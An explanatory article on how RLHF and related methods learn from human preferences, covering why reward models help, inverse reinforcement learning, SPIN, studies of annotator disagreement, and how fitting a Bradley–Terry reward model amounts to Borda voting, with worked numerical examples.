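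| Opening | Scores of its possible summaries | Sum of $e^r$ | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 0, 0 | 9.39 | 37% |
| Second | 2, 2, 0 | 15.78 | 63% |

This assumes that $\beta = 1$ and that the reference model gives all six summaries the same probability. The judge needs one rule about finished summaries, but the writer has to choose the first word before there is a summary to judge, so its probabilities must reflect the summaries each opening tends to produce. With real summaries of 50 tokens, the number of possible continuations is enormous.

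DPO does not avoid this difficulty. It computes scores from the probabilities of an answer's tokens, so it has to learn how to write in order to learn the scores. The proof shows that a judge that scores answers can be turned into a writer, and a writer into a judge, but the first conversion is hard and the second is easy.

This still doesn't explain why the reward model would need fewer examples, since in these experiments it was as large as the language model and could represent equally complicated rules. Swamy and colleagues point to evidence that large neural networks, trained in the usual way, tend to learn simple functions when simple ones fit the data. If a simple rule explains most of the comparisons, the reward model will probably learn it. The second stage then only has to search among writers that are best according to some simple judge, which rules out most possible writers.

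They prove that direct training would reach the same result if it could restrict its search in this way, but nobody knows a convenient way to do that without first fitting a reward model. RLHF's advantage would then come from how it searches, which would not violate the data-processing inequality.

Some evidence suggests that a relatively simple model can judge summaries. When Swamy and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of several summaries, one much smaller than the language model did almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one gave no clear benefit. Stiennon and colleagues had found that their reward models could detect small but important changes. When annotators made minimal edits to improve summaries, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers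 swapped people's roles in a summary, for example by saying that the wife had left the husband when he had left her, the reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

### Taking the gap away

If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. That does not obviously follow from the rival explanations. Swamy and colleagues tested the prediction on two such tasks.

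In one experiment, the models wrote two-word summaries. A model that can judge such short summaries well can already write them nearly as well, because it has few tokens to plan and can score the possible next words and choose the best. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs, picked the winners and judged the results. Online training improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most.

In the other experiment, the researchers kept the summaries at normal length but replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that scores a summary by the words it shares, in the same order, with the human summary. A judge could predict this score exactly only by memorising the human summary of every post, and a writer that had memorised them could just copy them out. Online training did not help here, but a second pass of offline DPO helped slightly, so the models had not already reached the highest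 possible score.

These are good tests because the results could have contradicted the explanation. But each task changed more than the difficulty of judging. Two-word summaries leave less room for one answer to be better than another, and 25 attempts at a low temperature may include many duplicates. In the ROUGE-L task, the reward model had no access to the human summaries of new posts, so it may have scored summaries inaccurately, which would make online training useless whichever explanation is right.

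The explanation also predicts that the advantage will disappear with enough comparisons, because direct training could then learn every detail of good writing. Swamy and colleagues saw no sign of this as they increased the data, and concluded that even the full dataset was far too small. That may well be true, but it makes the prediction hard to test.

They claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. The experiments covered one main task, used fairly small models and relied mostly on GPT-4o's judgement, so it is too early to consider the question settled for current systems. The explanation could be tested further on tasks that need more planning, such as long conversations or work with software tools, where the advantage should be larger.

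### From two uses of preferences to demonstrations

All of these tests compare two ways of using preferences rather than preferences with demonstrations, so they can't supply the baseline missing from OpenAI's experiments.

There are two kinds of generation–verification gap. Swamy and colleagues study the first, which is the difference between how much data a neural network needs to learn to judge answers and how much it needs to learn to write them. The second is in the annotators. For example, a person could recognise Hopper's backflip but couldn't have shown the robot how to do one. If annotators can recognise answers that are better than any they could write, their comparisons contain information that their demonstrations lack.

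The gap between judging and writing can be different for annotators and for a network. Most people who can judge a summary of a Reddit post can also write a decent one, so the annotators' gap there is probably small, but a network might still find judging easier to learn than writing. In that case, a developer could in principle have annotators write demonstrations, infer a judge from them, and use it to train a network to write. This would give some of the benefits of RLHF without any comparisons.

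### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, apply the idea to language models. They look for a reward model $r$ whose best language model, after the usual KL penalty, gives the demonstrations as high a probability as possible. With $\beta = 1$, the target formula gives

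$$\ln p^*(y \mid x) = \ln p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + r(x, y) - \ln Z(x).$$

Raising this for a demonstration $y$ means raising its score while keeping $Z(x)$ down. The quantity $Z(x)$ grows when the scores of other answers rise, especially those the model would give often. Training therefore raises the scores of demonstrations and lowers the scores of the model's own answers. Zeng and colleagues alternate between improving the reward model this way and training the language model to score well on it.

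One argument for the method is that SFT can cause drift in long answers. In theory, the harm from imitation errors can grow with the square of an answer's length, so doubling the length could quadruple the harm. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this argument applies so easily to language models. A robot can learn to recover from its own mistakes by practicing with them, but a language model normally can't delete a token it has already written.

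Zeng and colleagues report that their method did better than SFT on the same kind of data, with ChatGPT judging the answers. They tested models of one and seven billion parameters on Reddit summaries and general chat. They also found that the inferred reward could predict people's choices on a separate preference dataset. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) argues that SFT itself benefits from learning a reward. So demonstrations seem to contain information about preferences that plain imitation misses. But Zeng and colleagues compare their method with others that use only demonstrations, so their results don't show that it can replace comparisons.

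There is also a limit to what any such method can infer. The quantity that Zeng and colleagues maximise is the probability of the demonstrations, as in SFT. The interview example, with its 60/30/10 split, shows the consequence. Suppose the reference model gives all three answers the same probability. The reward that best explains the demonstrations is the one whose target is exactly 60/30/10. If we set A's score to 0 in each case, we get these scores:

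| Answer | Score inferred from demonstrations | Score inferred from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A: generic tips | 0 | 0 |
| B: essay on sleep | −0.69 | 0.41 |
| C: two steps and reassurance | −1.79 | 1.39 |

The order is reversed because the method has to assume that annotators write better answers more often, and here they don't. If SFT has already produced the 60/30/10 split and we use that model as the reference model, the inferred scores are all equal, because the reference model already accounts for the split.

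A real reward model has to cover thousands of prompts and can't fit each one so exactly, which may help it. If a simple rule such as "answer the question first" explains most demonstrations, the reward model may apply it even to prompts where many annotators did something else. This can improve on imitation, but it depends on most annotators following the rule.

### Playing against its own answers

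Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses demonstrations more simply. For each prompt, the current model writes an answer. SPIN pairs that answer with the demonstration, labels the demonstration as preferred, and trains the model on the pair in much the same way as DPO. The improved model then writes new answers, and the process repeats.

This looks as if it should teach more than SFT, because the model now gets examples of what to avoid. Swamy and colleagues prove that in one version of SPIN it makes no difference on average. That version raises the log-probability of the demonstration and lowers that of the model's own answer by the same weight for every pair. The first part is SFT. The average effect of the second part is

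$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla \ln p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0,$$

where $\nabla$ is the direction in which a change to the parameters increases a quantity fastest. The reference model drops out because its probabilities are fixed. What remains is zero because the probabilities of all answers always add up to one.

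We can check this with the 60/30/10 model. Suppose each answer has one adjustable number that determines its probability. A step that makes A more likely raises A's number by 0.4 units, and a step that makes B or C more likely lowers it by 0.6 units. If we take each step as often as the model gives that answer, the average change in A's number is $0.6 \times 0.4 - 0.3 \times 0.6 - 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0$. Reversing every step, as SPIN does for losing answers, still gives zero. The proportions in any single batch will differ slightly from the model's probabilities, so the reversed steps add noise to SFT without changing its average direction.

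The usual version of SPIN gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly, so the steps may not cancel and the proof does not apply. Swamy and colleagues accept that such methods have beaten plain SFT in experiments. Zeng and colleagues report that their method does better than SPIN, and attribute this to keeping the reward model and the language model separate.

SPIN also labels the demonstration as better than the model's answer without anyone comparing the two. That assumption is reasonable when the model is weak and the demonstrator is an expert. But in the Reddit experiment, annotators preferred the large supervised model's summary to the post author's 43% of the time, so they would have disagreed with 43% of SPIN's labels for that model, and with about 70% for the best feedback-trained model. Once a model writes better than its demonstrators, a developer needs somebody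 to compare answers in order to improve it further.

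## How often do people disagree about which answer is better, and why?

A reward model learns from annotators' choices, so it matters whether a second annotator would have made the same ones. In the summarisation experiments, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with their annotators 77% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points, so the difference may be due to chance. Even with a shared written standard and very short summaries to judge, people chose differently about one time in four.

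An agreement rate like 73% can arise in two different ways. Suppose one summary in each pair is truly better, and each researcher spots it 84% of the time. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 = 73\%$ of the time. Alternatively, suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 84% of people like detailed summaries and 16% like brief ones. Two people picked at random again agree 73% of the time. Collecting more labels would reveal the better summary in the first case, but would only measure the size of the majority in the second.

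### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement includes agreement by chance. If two annotators judged the same 100 pairs of answers by flipping coins, they would agree on about 50 of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this.

| | Second annotator prefers long | Second annotator prefers short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator prefers long | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| First annotator prefers short | 15 | 20 | 35 |
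| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

They agree on 70 pairs. But each prefers the long answer 65% of the time, so if their choices had nothing to do with each other, they would still agree on $0.65^2 + 0.35^2 = 54.5\%$ of pairs. Kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with this chance agreement $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.545}{1 - 0.545} = 0.34.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If both annotators had preferred long answers only half the time, the same 70% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.40.

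Many annotators also say how strong their preference is. Weighted kappa can use these ratings to count some disagreements more heavily than others. In the quadratic version, the weight is the square of the number of steps between two labels, so a disagreement between opposite ends of a five-point scale counts 16 times as much as one between neighbouring points. Kappa is one minus the ratio of the average observed weight to the average weight expected by chance.

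### Two datasets with several annotators per pair

Earlier public preference datasets did not show when annotators disagreed, because they had one annotator per pair or merged several labels into one. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets whose prompts came mainly from real users.

For MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. They either called a tie or chose one answer as slightly or significantly better. For HelpSteer2, three to five annotators judged each of about 12,000 pairs, scoring the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated the difference between the scores as the preference. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out pairs with high disagreement.

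The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Weighted kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, which means the average squared gap between annotators' labels was 73% of the gap expected by chance for MultiPref and 61% for HelpSteer2.

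A pair counts toward the 39% if even one of four annotators dissents, so the figure doesn't mean that 39% of people reject the majority's choice. If each annotator independently sided with the majority 84% of the time, about half of all pairs would have at least one dissenter. The two percentages also come from different numbers of annotators and different ways of asking, so they don't show that HelpSteer2's annotators were more alike.

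Still, many of the disagreements were serious. In 74 of 500 MultiPref test pairs, one annotator found the first answer significantly better while another found the second significantly better. The same was true of 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 test pairs.

### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read through samples of diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
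|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Told to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | Asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one answer takes 356 words and the other 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | One comparison of two hot-pot styles uses a numbered list, the other uses headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes imitate the poem "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
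| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat assume different amounts of physics | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | One answer lists ways to discipline a pet physically, the other says none is acceptable | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | One answer attempts a garbled sum, the other says it can't | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | One answer helps design a game about overthrowing the US government, the other declines | 5% | 4% |
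| Two kinds of refusal | Two answers object to a loaded question about an ethnic group in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Two answers to a number-theory question each name an algorithm for a different problem | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences explain most disagreement. More than 75% of it involved things like length, complexity or different readings of an unclear prompt.

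The percentages are rough, because when three of the researchers independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.59 on one and 0.58 on the other. It is also hard to tell preferences from mistakes. An annotator who prefers a 356-word answer about necklaces may like the detail or may have mistaken length for care. But errors appeared in at most a quarter of the pairs annotators disagreed on, so carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

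The causes of disagreement also depend on the prompts. Disagreements over which of two refusals was better made up a fifth of the MultiPref cases and none of the HelpSteer2 cases. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests, which produce more refusals.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also separates errors from disagreement, but more narrowly. It filters out logically inconsistent labels as errors. Its example of genuine disagreement is two annotators who prefer the same answer but rate the losing one differently, one as normal and the other as bad. In the pairs Zhang and colleagues studied, people disagreed about which answer should win.

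### Reward models on divisive pairs

Developers often combine several annotators' labels by majority vote before they train a reward model. A pair on which annotators split three to one then gets the same label as a pair on which all four agreed.

Zhang and colleagues trained some Bradley–Terry reward models on the majority labels and others on every annotator's label. The table shows how confident the models were, measured as the average predicted chance that the answer they scored higher would win.

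| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Preferences diverged | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Preferences diverged strongly | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

The models favoured one answer about as strongly when people disagreed as when they agreed. On MultiPref, the models were most confident about the pairs of answers that people disagreed on most.

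Training on every label did not fix this. The models became less confident about everything and still scored divisive pairs like agreed ones, even though a well-fitted Bradley–Terry model should give each answer in an evenly split pair about a 50% chance of winning. One possible reason is that divisive pairs often contain very different answers. If long answers win slightly more often overall, a reward model may score a 356-word answer much higher than a 53-word one, even on a prompt where half the readers want the short one.

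### Predicting a spread as well as a score

The proposed remedy is a reward model that predicts two numbers for each answer, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The mean represents how good people find the answer on average, and the standard deviation how much their opinions vary. For two answers A and B, the difference between their rewards follows a normal distribution:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big).$$

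The correlation $\rho$ accounts for people's tendency to judge similar answers alike. During training, the researchers estimated it from the share of annotators who called the pair a tie.

The model turns this difference into labels. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 means a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 means A is slightly better, and anything higher means A is significantly better. Negative differences favour B, with the same cut-offs. Training brings the predicted share of each label close to the share of annotators who chose it.

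Suppose A's mean is one point above B's. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that almost nobody will prefer B. If it is 2, the model predicts that 40% of people will find A significantly better and 23% will prefer B. A model that predicts only the two means would make the same prediction in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to test whether such models could find divisive pairs. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher disagreement score to a random pair on which people strongly diverged than to a random pair on which they agreed. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

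On MultiPref, the ordinary model trained on majority labels scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, while the model with a mean and a spread scored 0.62. On HelpSteer2, the best approach predicted how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5 and flagged answers likely to get both ones and fives. It scored 0.65, compared with 0.49 for the better of the two Bradley–Terry models.

The model with a mean and a spread predicted preferences as accurately as ordinary models, so detecting disagreement didn't reduce accuracy there. On HelpSteer2, the approach with the highest AUROC was about two points less accurate. A larger model wouldn't necessarily help, since an existing reward model with 70 billion parameters scored only 0.40 on MultiPref.

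But a detector that scores 0.62 still ranks a diverging pair below an agreed one almost four times in ten, so a developer who used it to remove diverging pairs would also remove many agreed ones. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) continues this line of work on four datasets, including versions of MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

All of these methods depend on several people's labels. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) therefore urges developers to release each annotator's labels. It cites an analysis finding that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

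### Do people in different countries want different answers?

HelpSteer2's annotators all lived in the United States, so they may disagree less than people worldwide would. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. Participants wrote their own prompts, often about their values or a controversial subject, and rated answers from up to four of 21 models.

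The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. One model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, another ranked seven places higher among those from Africa, and a third ranked four places lower among those from the United States. The ranking also depended on the subject of the conversation. Zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

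Some of this variation is noise, and some arises because people asked about different things. But the researchers found differences even among people who asked the same question, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked the models.

Kirk and colleagues also found that no model was the favourite of a majority. In the representative US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared with three others chosen at random. Luck alone would give 25%, so the model was clearly popular even without a majority.

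A follow-up suggests that people's preferences have a lot in common. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants after two years. When they reread what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92% said it still reflected their preferences. Each participant then talked to four models without knowing which was which. One model had learned from everyone's PRISM ratings, and another had also learned that participant's own preferences.

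Training on everyone's ratings raised a model's average score by 4.3 points out of 100. Adding the individual's preferences brought the gain to 5.8 points, so about three-quarters of it came from everyone's ratings.

This is good evidence against the idea that everyone needs a completely different model, but it doesn't show that individual differences are small. The original dataset averaged only about 45 ratings per person, perhaps too few to learn someone's tastes. People are also inconsistent. When participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, they put the same model first only 69% of the time. Some of what people had in common was a preference for longer answers, since an extra 100 characters in an opening answer raised its odds of being chosen by 57%.

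### What people say they want

Before talking to any model, the PRISM participants described in a few sentences how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted these descriptions by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49%, and every other value was below 25%.

Low figures for other values are not evidence that people disagree. Only 22% asked for politeness, but the other 78% presumably did not want rudeness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale make the same point about their data, which record what first came to respondents' minds.

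People's differing ideas of truthfulness are better evidence of disagreement. Some wanted the consensus of experts, with sources. Others wanted all sides of a question so that they could decide for themselves, and a few wanted facts that experts or institutions might consider unacceptable. An answer that reports the scientific consensus on a disputed subject might therefore seem truthful to the first group and censored to the last.

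People clearly disagreed about other values. Of the 15% who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't and the rest had mixed feelings. Of the 11% who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% wanted them and 23% opposed them. The size of these splits is uncertain because the groups are small and sorting the descriptions was subjective, with a kappa of 0.49 between the two people who did it.

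Many participants gave conditional instructions, for example that an AI should never sound human unless the user asks. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that binary comparisons can't capture such conditions. That is true of a single comparison, but a set of comparisons could capture this condition if only some of the prompts included the request. Conditions that depend on something the prompt doesn't mention, such as the user's age, are harder to capture.

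### A missing fact, a taste or a value

People may disagree about which answer is better because they are missing a fact about the user, have different tastes or hold conflicting values, and "the best answer" means something different in each case.

When a prompt leaves out a fact, annotators may disagree because they are answering different questions. The user who asked for a pretend database server might want to practise database commands or read a comic monologue, and the prompt doesn't say which. Annotators who knew the purpose would probably agree on the best answer for it. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, while Malaysia, including Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. Choosing between "1957" and "1963" would hide the fact that both are right, and one sentence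 could give both dates.

A model can also ask the user for the missing fact, but this may lower its score in evaluations. In WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades other models' answers, Zhang and colleagues found six ambiguous prompts to which some model had replied with a question. The question lost in five of them. Six cases are very few, but the result was similar in a larger test on ambiguous prompts, where an AI judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several meanings and 6.9 to requests to clarify.

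People's tastes differ even when everyone understands the task. Annotators can know what a "Jabberwocky" recipe is for and still prefer different poems. Each reader may have a best answer, but there is no reason to expect one answer to be best for all of them, and a majority vote only shows which answer is most popular. These disagreements usually matter little, because a reader who dislikes a long answer can ask for a shorter one.

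When values conflict, people may disagree about which answer is better even if they know everything about the user. They could know that the person who wants to discipline a pet physically would like a list of methods, and still disagree about whether a model should provide one. The pet's interests count too, and people weigh them differently, so calling one answer the best means taking a side.

When people disagreed about whether an answer that complied was better than one that refused, the AI judge that Zhang and colleagues tested chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. In 21 such cases on the WildBench benchmark, its judge always chose the complying answer. A developer who relied on these scores would be favoring compliance without having decided to.

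People who disagree about which answer is best may still find the other answers acceptable. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge three answers to each of 107 prompts, many of them about culture, religion or other sensitive subjects. Three of the participants judged each prompt, and they could accept as many answers as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three people, though not necessarily the same two.

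Chua and colleagues take this as a sign that several legitimate interpretations coexist. The number alone can't show that, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have produced the same result for about 80% of prompts. The study does show that participants often accepted more than one answer to a prompt, which a forced choice between two answers could not have recorded.

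## Which answer does training treat as best when people disagree?

A reward model has to give each answer one score, even when annotators want different answers. Any procedure that turns many people's choices into one ranking is a voting rule, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats methods of fitting a reward model as "loss-based voting rules". The usual method, fitting a Bradley–Terry model, matches the Borda count, a voting rule that can put an answer first even when most people prefer a different one.

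### Three answers and 100 people

Suppose a user asks whether gold or silver makes a better gift. Answer X is two sentences long, Y is a paragraph and Z is a page. Of 100 people, 55 like short answers and rank X first, Y second and Z third. The other 45 find X too short and rank Y first, Z second and X third.

X beats each of the other answers by 55 votes to 45. In social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences, an option that beats every other option in head-to-head votes is called a Condorcet winner.

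An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Forty-five percent of people prefer Y to X and everyone prefers Y to Z, so Y's Borda score against the other two is 0.725, the average of 0.45 and 1.

| Answer | Beats X | Beats Y | Beats Z | Borda score | Fitted Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0 |
| Y | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 0.53 |
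| Z | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | −0.99 |

The last column comes from fitting one score per answer to all the win rates, with X's score set to 0. Y has the highest score. If the reference model gives the three answers equally often and $\beta = 0.25$, the trained model should give Y 89% of the time and X 11%.

Now suppose the developer never collected any comparisons with Z. X beats Y by 55 to 45, so X gets the higher score. Training now treats X as the best answer, even though nobody has changed their mind about X or Y.

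### Why the fit follows Borda scores

Take a single prompt, and let $p(a \succ b)$ be the share of people who prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$. For each comparison, the developer draws two answers independently from the same distribution $D$. The Borda score of $a$ is then

$$\text{Borda}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\big[p(a \succ c)\big],$$

where comparing an answer with itself counts as half a win. (The table leaves out such comparisons, which doesn't affect the order.)

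The theorem requires that the developer has enough comparisons to know the true shares, that the reward model can give each answer any score regardless of the others, and that the loss has a minimum at finite scores. Under these conditions, $a$ gets a higher fitted score than $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda score.

The proof starts with one pair, $a$ and $c$. Write $t = r(a) - r(c)$ for the gap between their scores and $p$ for $p(a \succ c)$. The average loss on this pair and its derivative are

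$$-p \ln \sigma(t) - (1 - p) \ln\big(1 - \sigma(t)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma(t) - p.$$

So raising $a$'s score lowers the loss on this pair if the model predicts too few wins for $a$, and increases it if the model predicts too many. At the minimum, these effects cancel out over all the answers that $a$ might face:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(a) - r(c))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\big[p(a \succ c)\big] = \text{Borda}(a).$$

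The fit therefore gets each answer's average win rate right, even if it gets every individual pair wrong. In the example, it predicts that Y beats X 63% of the time and Z 82% of the time. The true figures are 45% and 100%, but the average is 72.5% in both cases.

Let $f(s) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}[\sigma(s - r(c))]$, the average predicted win rate of an answer with score $s$. This function increases with $s$, and by the previous equation, $\text{Borda}(a) = f(r(a))$ for every answer $a$. Ranking answers by $r$ therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score, which completes the proof.

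According to Halpern and colleagues, the central equation appears in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and so did Lester Ford in 1957, but all four assumed that the win rates came from a Bradley–Terry model. Anderson and colleagues stated the general result in 2009. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated it for RLHF and added a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a finite minimum even when one answer wins every comparison.

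The KL penalty does not change which answers training treats as best. Halpern and colleagues show that, at the exact optimum, the probabilities of the answers with the highest Borda scores rise by the largest factor. DPO has the same problem because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, it adds no theory of whose preferences count.

Real reward models don't meet the second condition, because they use the same parameters to score every answer. As an extreme example, suppose a reward model could only measure length. If longer answers won most comparisons, it would score a rambling answer above a short one even on a prompt where everyone chose the short one. In that case, a Borda count would rank the short answer higher. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model can contradict a unanimous choice whenever its score is a weighted sum of fixed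 features. They also report that later work extended the result to richer models. So training only approximates the rule that the theorem describes, and can give worse results.

### Information the reward model never receives

Preference data can contain disagreement even when it all comes from one person. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects annotators' choices but is not given to the reward model. This includes who the annotator was, what instructions they followed, facts only they could see, and passing lapses of judgement. Under the theorem's conditions, fitting the reward model combines all of these by Borda score.

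The main example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. Suppose 80% of students gain one unit of benefit when the assistant leaves the grant out, and the other 20% lose ten. Leaving it out wins 80% of comparisons, even though students lose 1.2 units on average.

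An answer's Borda score is also its average percentile in people's own rankings. A student who can't afford college without the grant and one who is mildly curious about it may both rank the information first, and their votes then count equally. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that this can be an advantage, because a system that gave full weight to the strongest preferences could end up serving extremists. They prove that the fit ranks answers by average benefit if hidden context causes the same kind of random variation for every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because the grant matters enormously to some students and hardly at all to others.

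The researchers also ran an experiment on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. A reward model trained on both halves has no information about which standard applied to which pair. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Matched people's judgements of helpfulness |
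|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious version predicts a range of scores for each answer, as Zhang and colleagues' models did, and ranks answers by the bottom of that range. This penalises answers that do well by one standard and badly by the other. The caution mattered, because without it the same model ranked the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time.

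Borda voting also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the gift example, the 55 people who like X could claim to prefer the page-long Z to Y. Y's Borda score would fall to 0.45 and Z's would rise to 0.50, so X would win with 0.55. Paid annotators probably have little reason to do this, but a group of users who cared about how a chatbot discusses their cause might try it.

### Majority labels

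If the developer reduces each pair in the gift example to its majority label before training, X wins both of its pairs, Y beats only Z, and Z wins none. The fit now ranks answers by how many pairs they win, which is known as the Copeland rule, so X comes first. Merging the labels, even if only to reduce noise, changes the best answer in this example from Y to X.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF also follows majorities if only one person labels each comparison. This may offer limited reassurance, because the majority for each pair is then just that one person's choice, and a random person comparing X with Y would still choose Y 45% of the time. A reward model also learns from many similar pairs, so in effect it may still combine several people's votes.

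### Near copies of an answer

Everyone in the gift example ranks Y and Z next to each other, so the numbers would be the same if Z were a copy of Y with a spelling mistake. Adding this worse copy makes Y beat X.

Repeating an answer can also change which one ranks first. Suppose the developer's answers include Y, Z and nine versions of X, which a model happened to paraphrase repeatedly and which people like equally. Each version of X now has a Borda score of 0.51, because most of its comparisons are ties with the other versions. Y's score falls to 0.505, which puts X back in first place.

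This problem is realistic because language models tend to produce many versions of the same few answers. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that adding a near copy of an answer should barely change a reward model's scores for the existing answers. The usual method of fitting reward models doesn't meet this standard. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. If the nine paraphrases share the weight of a single answer, Y leads again, as it did with one copy of X.

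The remedy requires a measure of how similar two answers are, and Halpern and colleagues note that its guarantee depends on which measure is used. The remedy also assumes that people's choices change gradually as an answer changes. That assumption fails if a single spelling mistake makes an answer lose every time to an otherwise identical one.

### A good compromise or a bland answer

One can reasonably argue for choosing Y because nobody ranks it last, while 45 people rank X last. Borda favours broadly acceptable answers, which is arguably what a company wants from a model that gives the same answers to millions of strangers.

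However, it can favour bland answers for the same reason. Suppose three grandchildren judge four birthday poems. Each loves a different poem, and all three put the same inoffensive poem second:

| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Funny | Inoffensive | Sad | Strange |
| Ben | Sad | Inoffensive | Strange | Funny |
| Cara | Strange | Inoffensive | Funny | Sad |

The inoffensive poem wins 67% of its comparisons and each of the others wins 44%, so training would favour the inoffensive poem even though nobody likes it best.

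But the inoffensive poem also beats each of the others by two votes to one, so majority rule would choose it too. Some of the blandness people blame on Borda would therefore remain under other voting rules. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) raises a criticism more specific to Borda, that it can reject a Condorcet winner because another option is more widely acceptable as a second choice, which is how X loses to Y.

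### When majorities go round in a circle

Majority rule has its own difficulty. Suppose three people rank the gift answers like this:

- The first prefers X to Y and Y to Z.
- The second prefers Y to Z and Z to X.
- The third prefers Z to X and X to Y.

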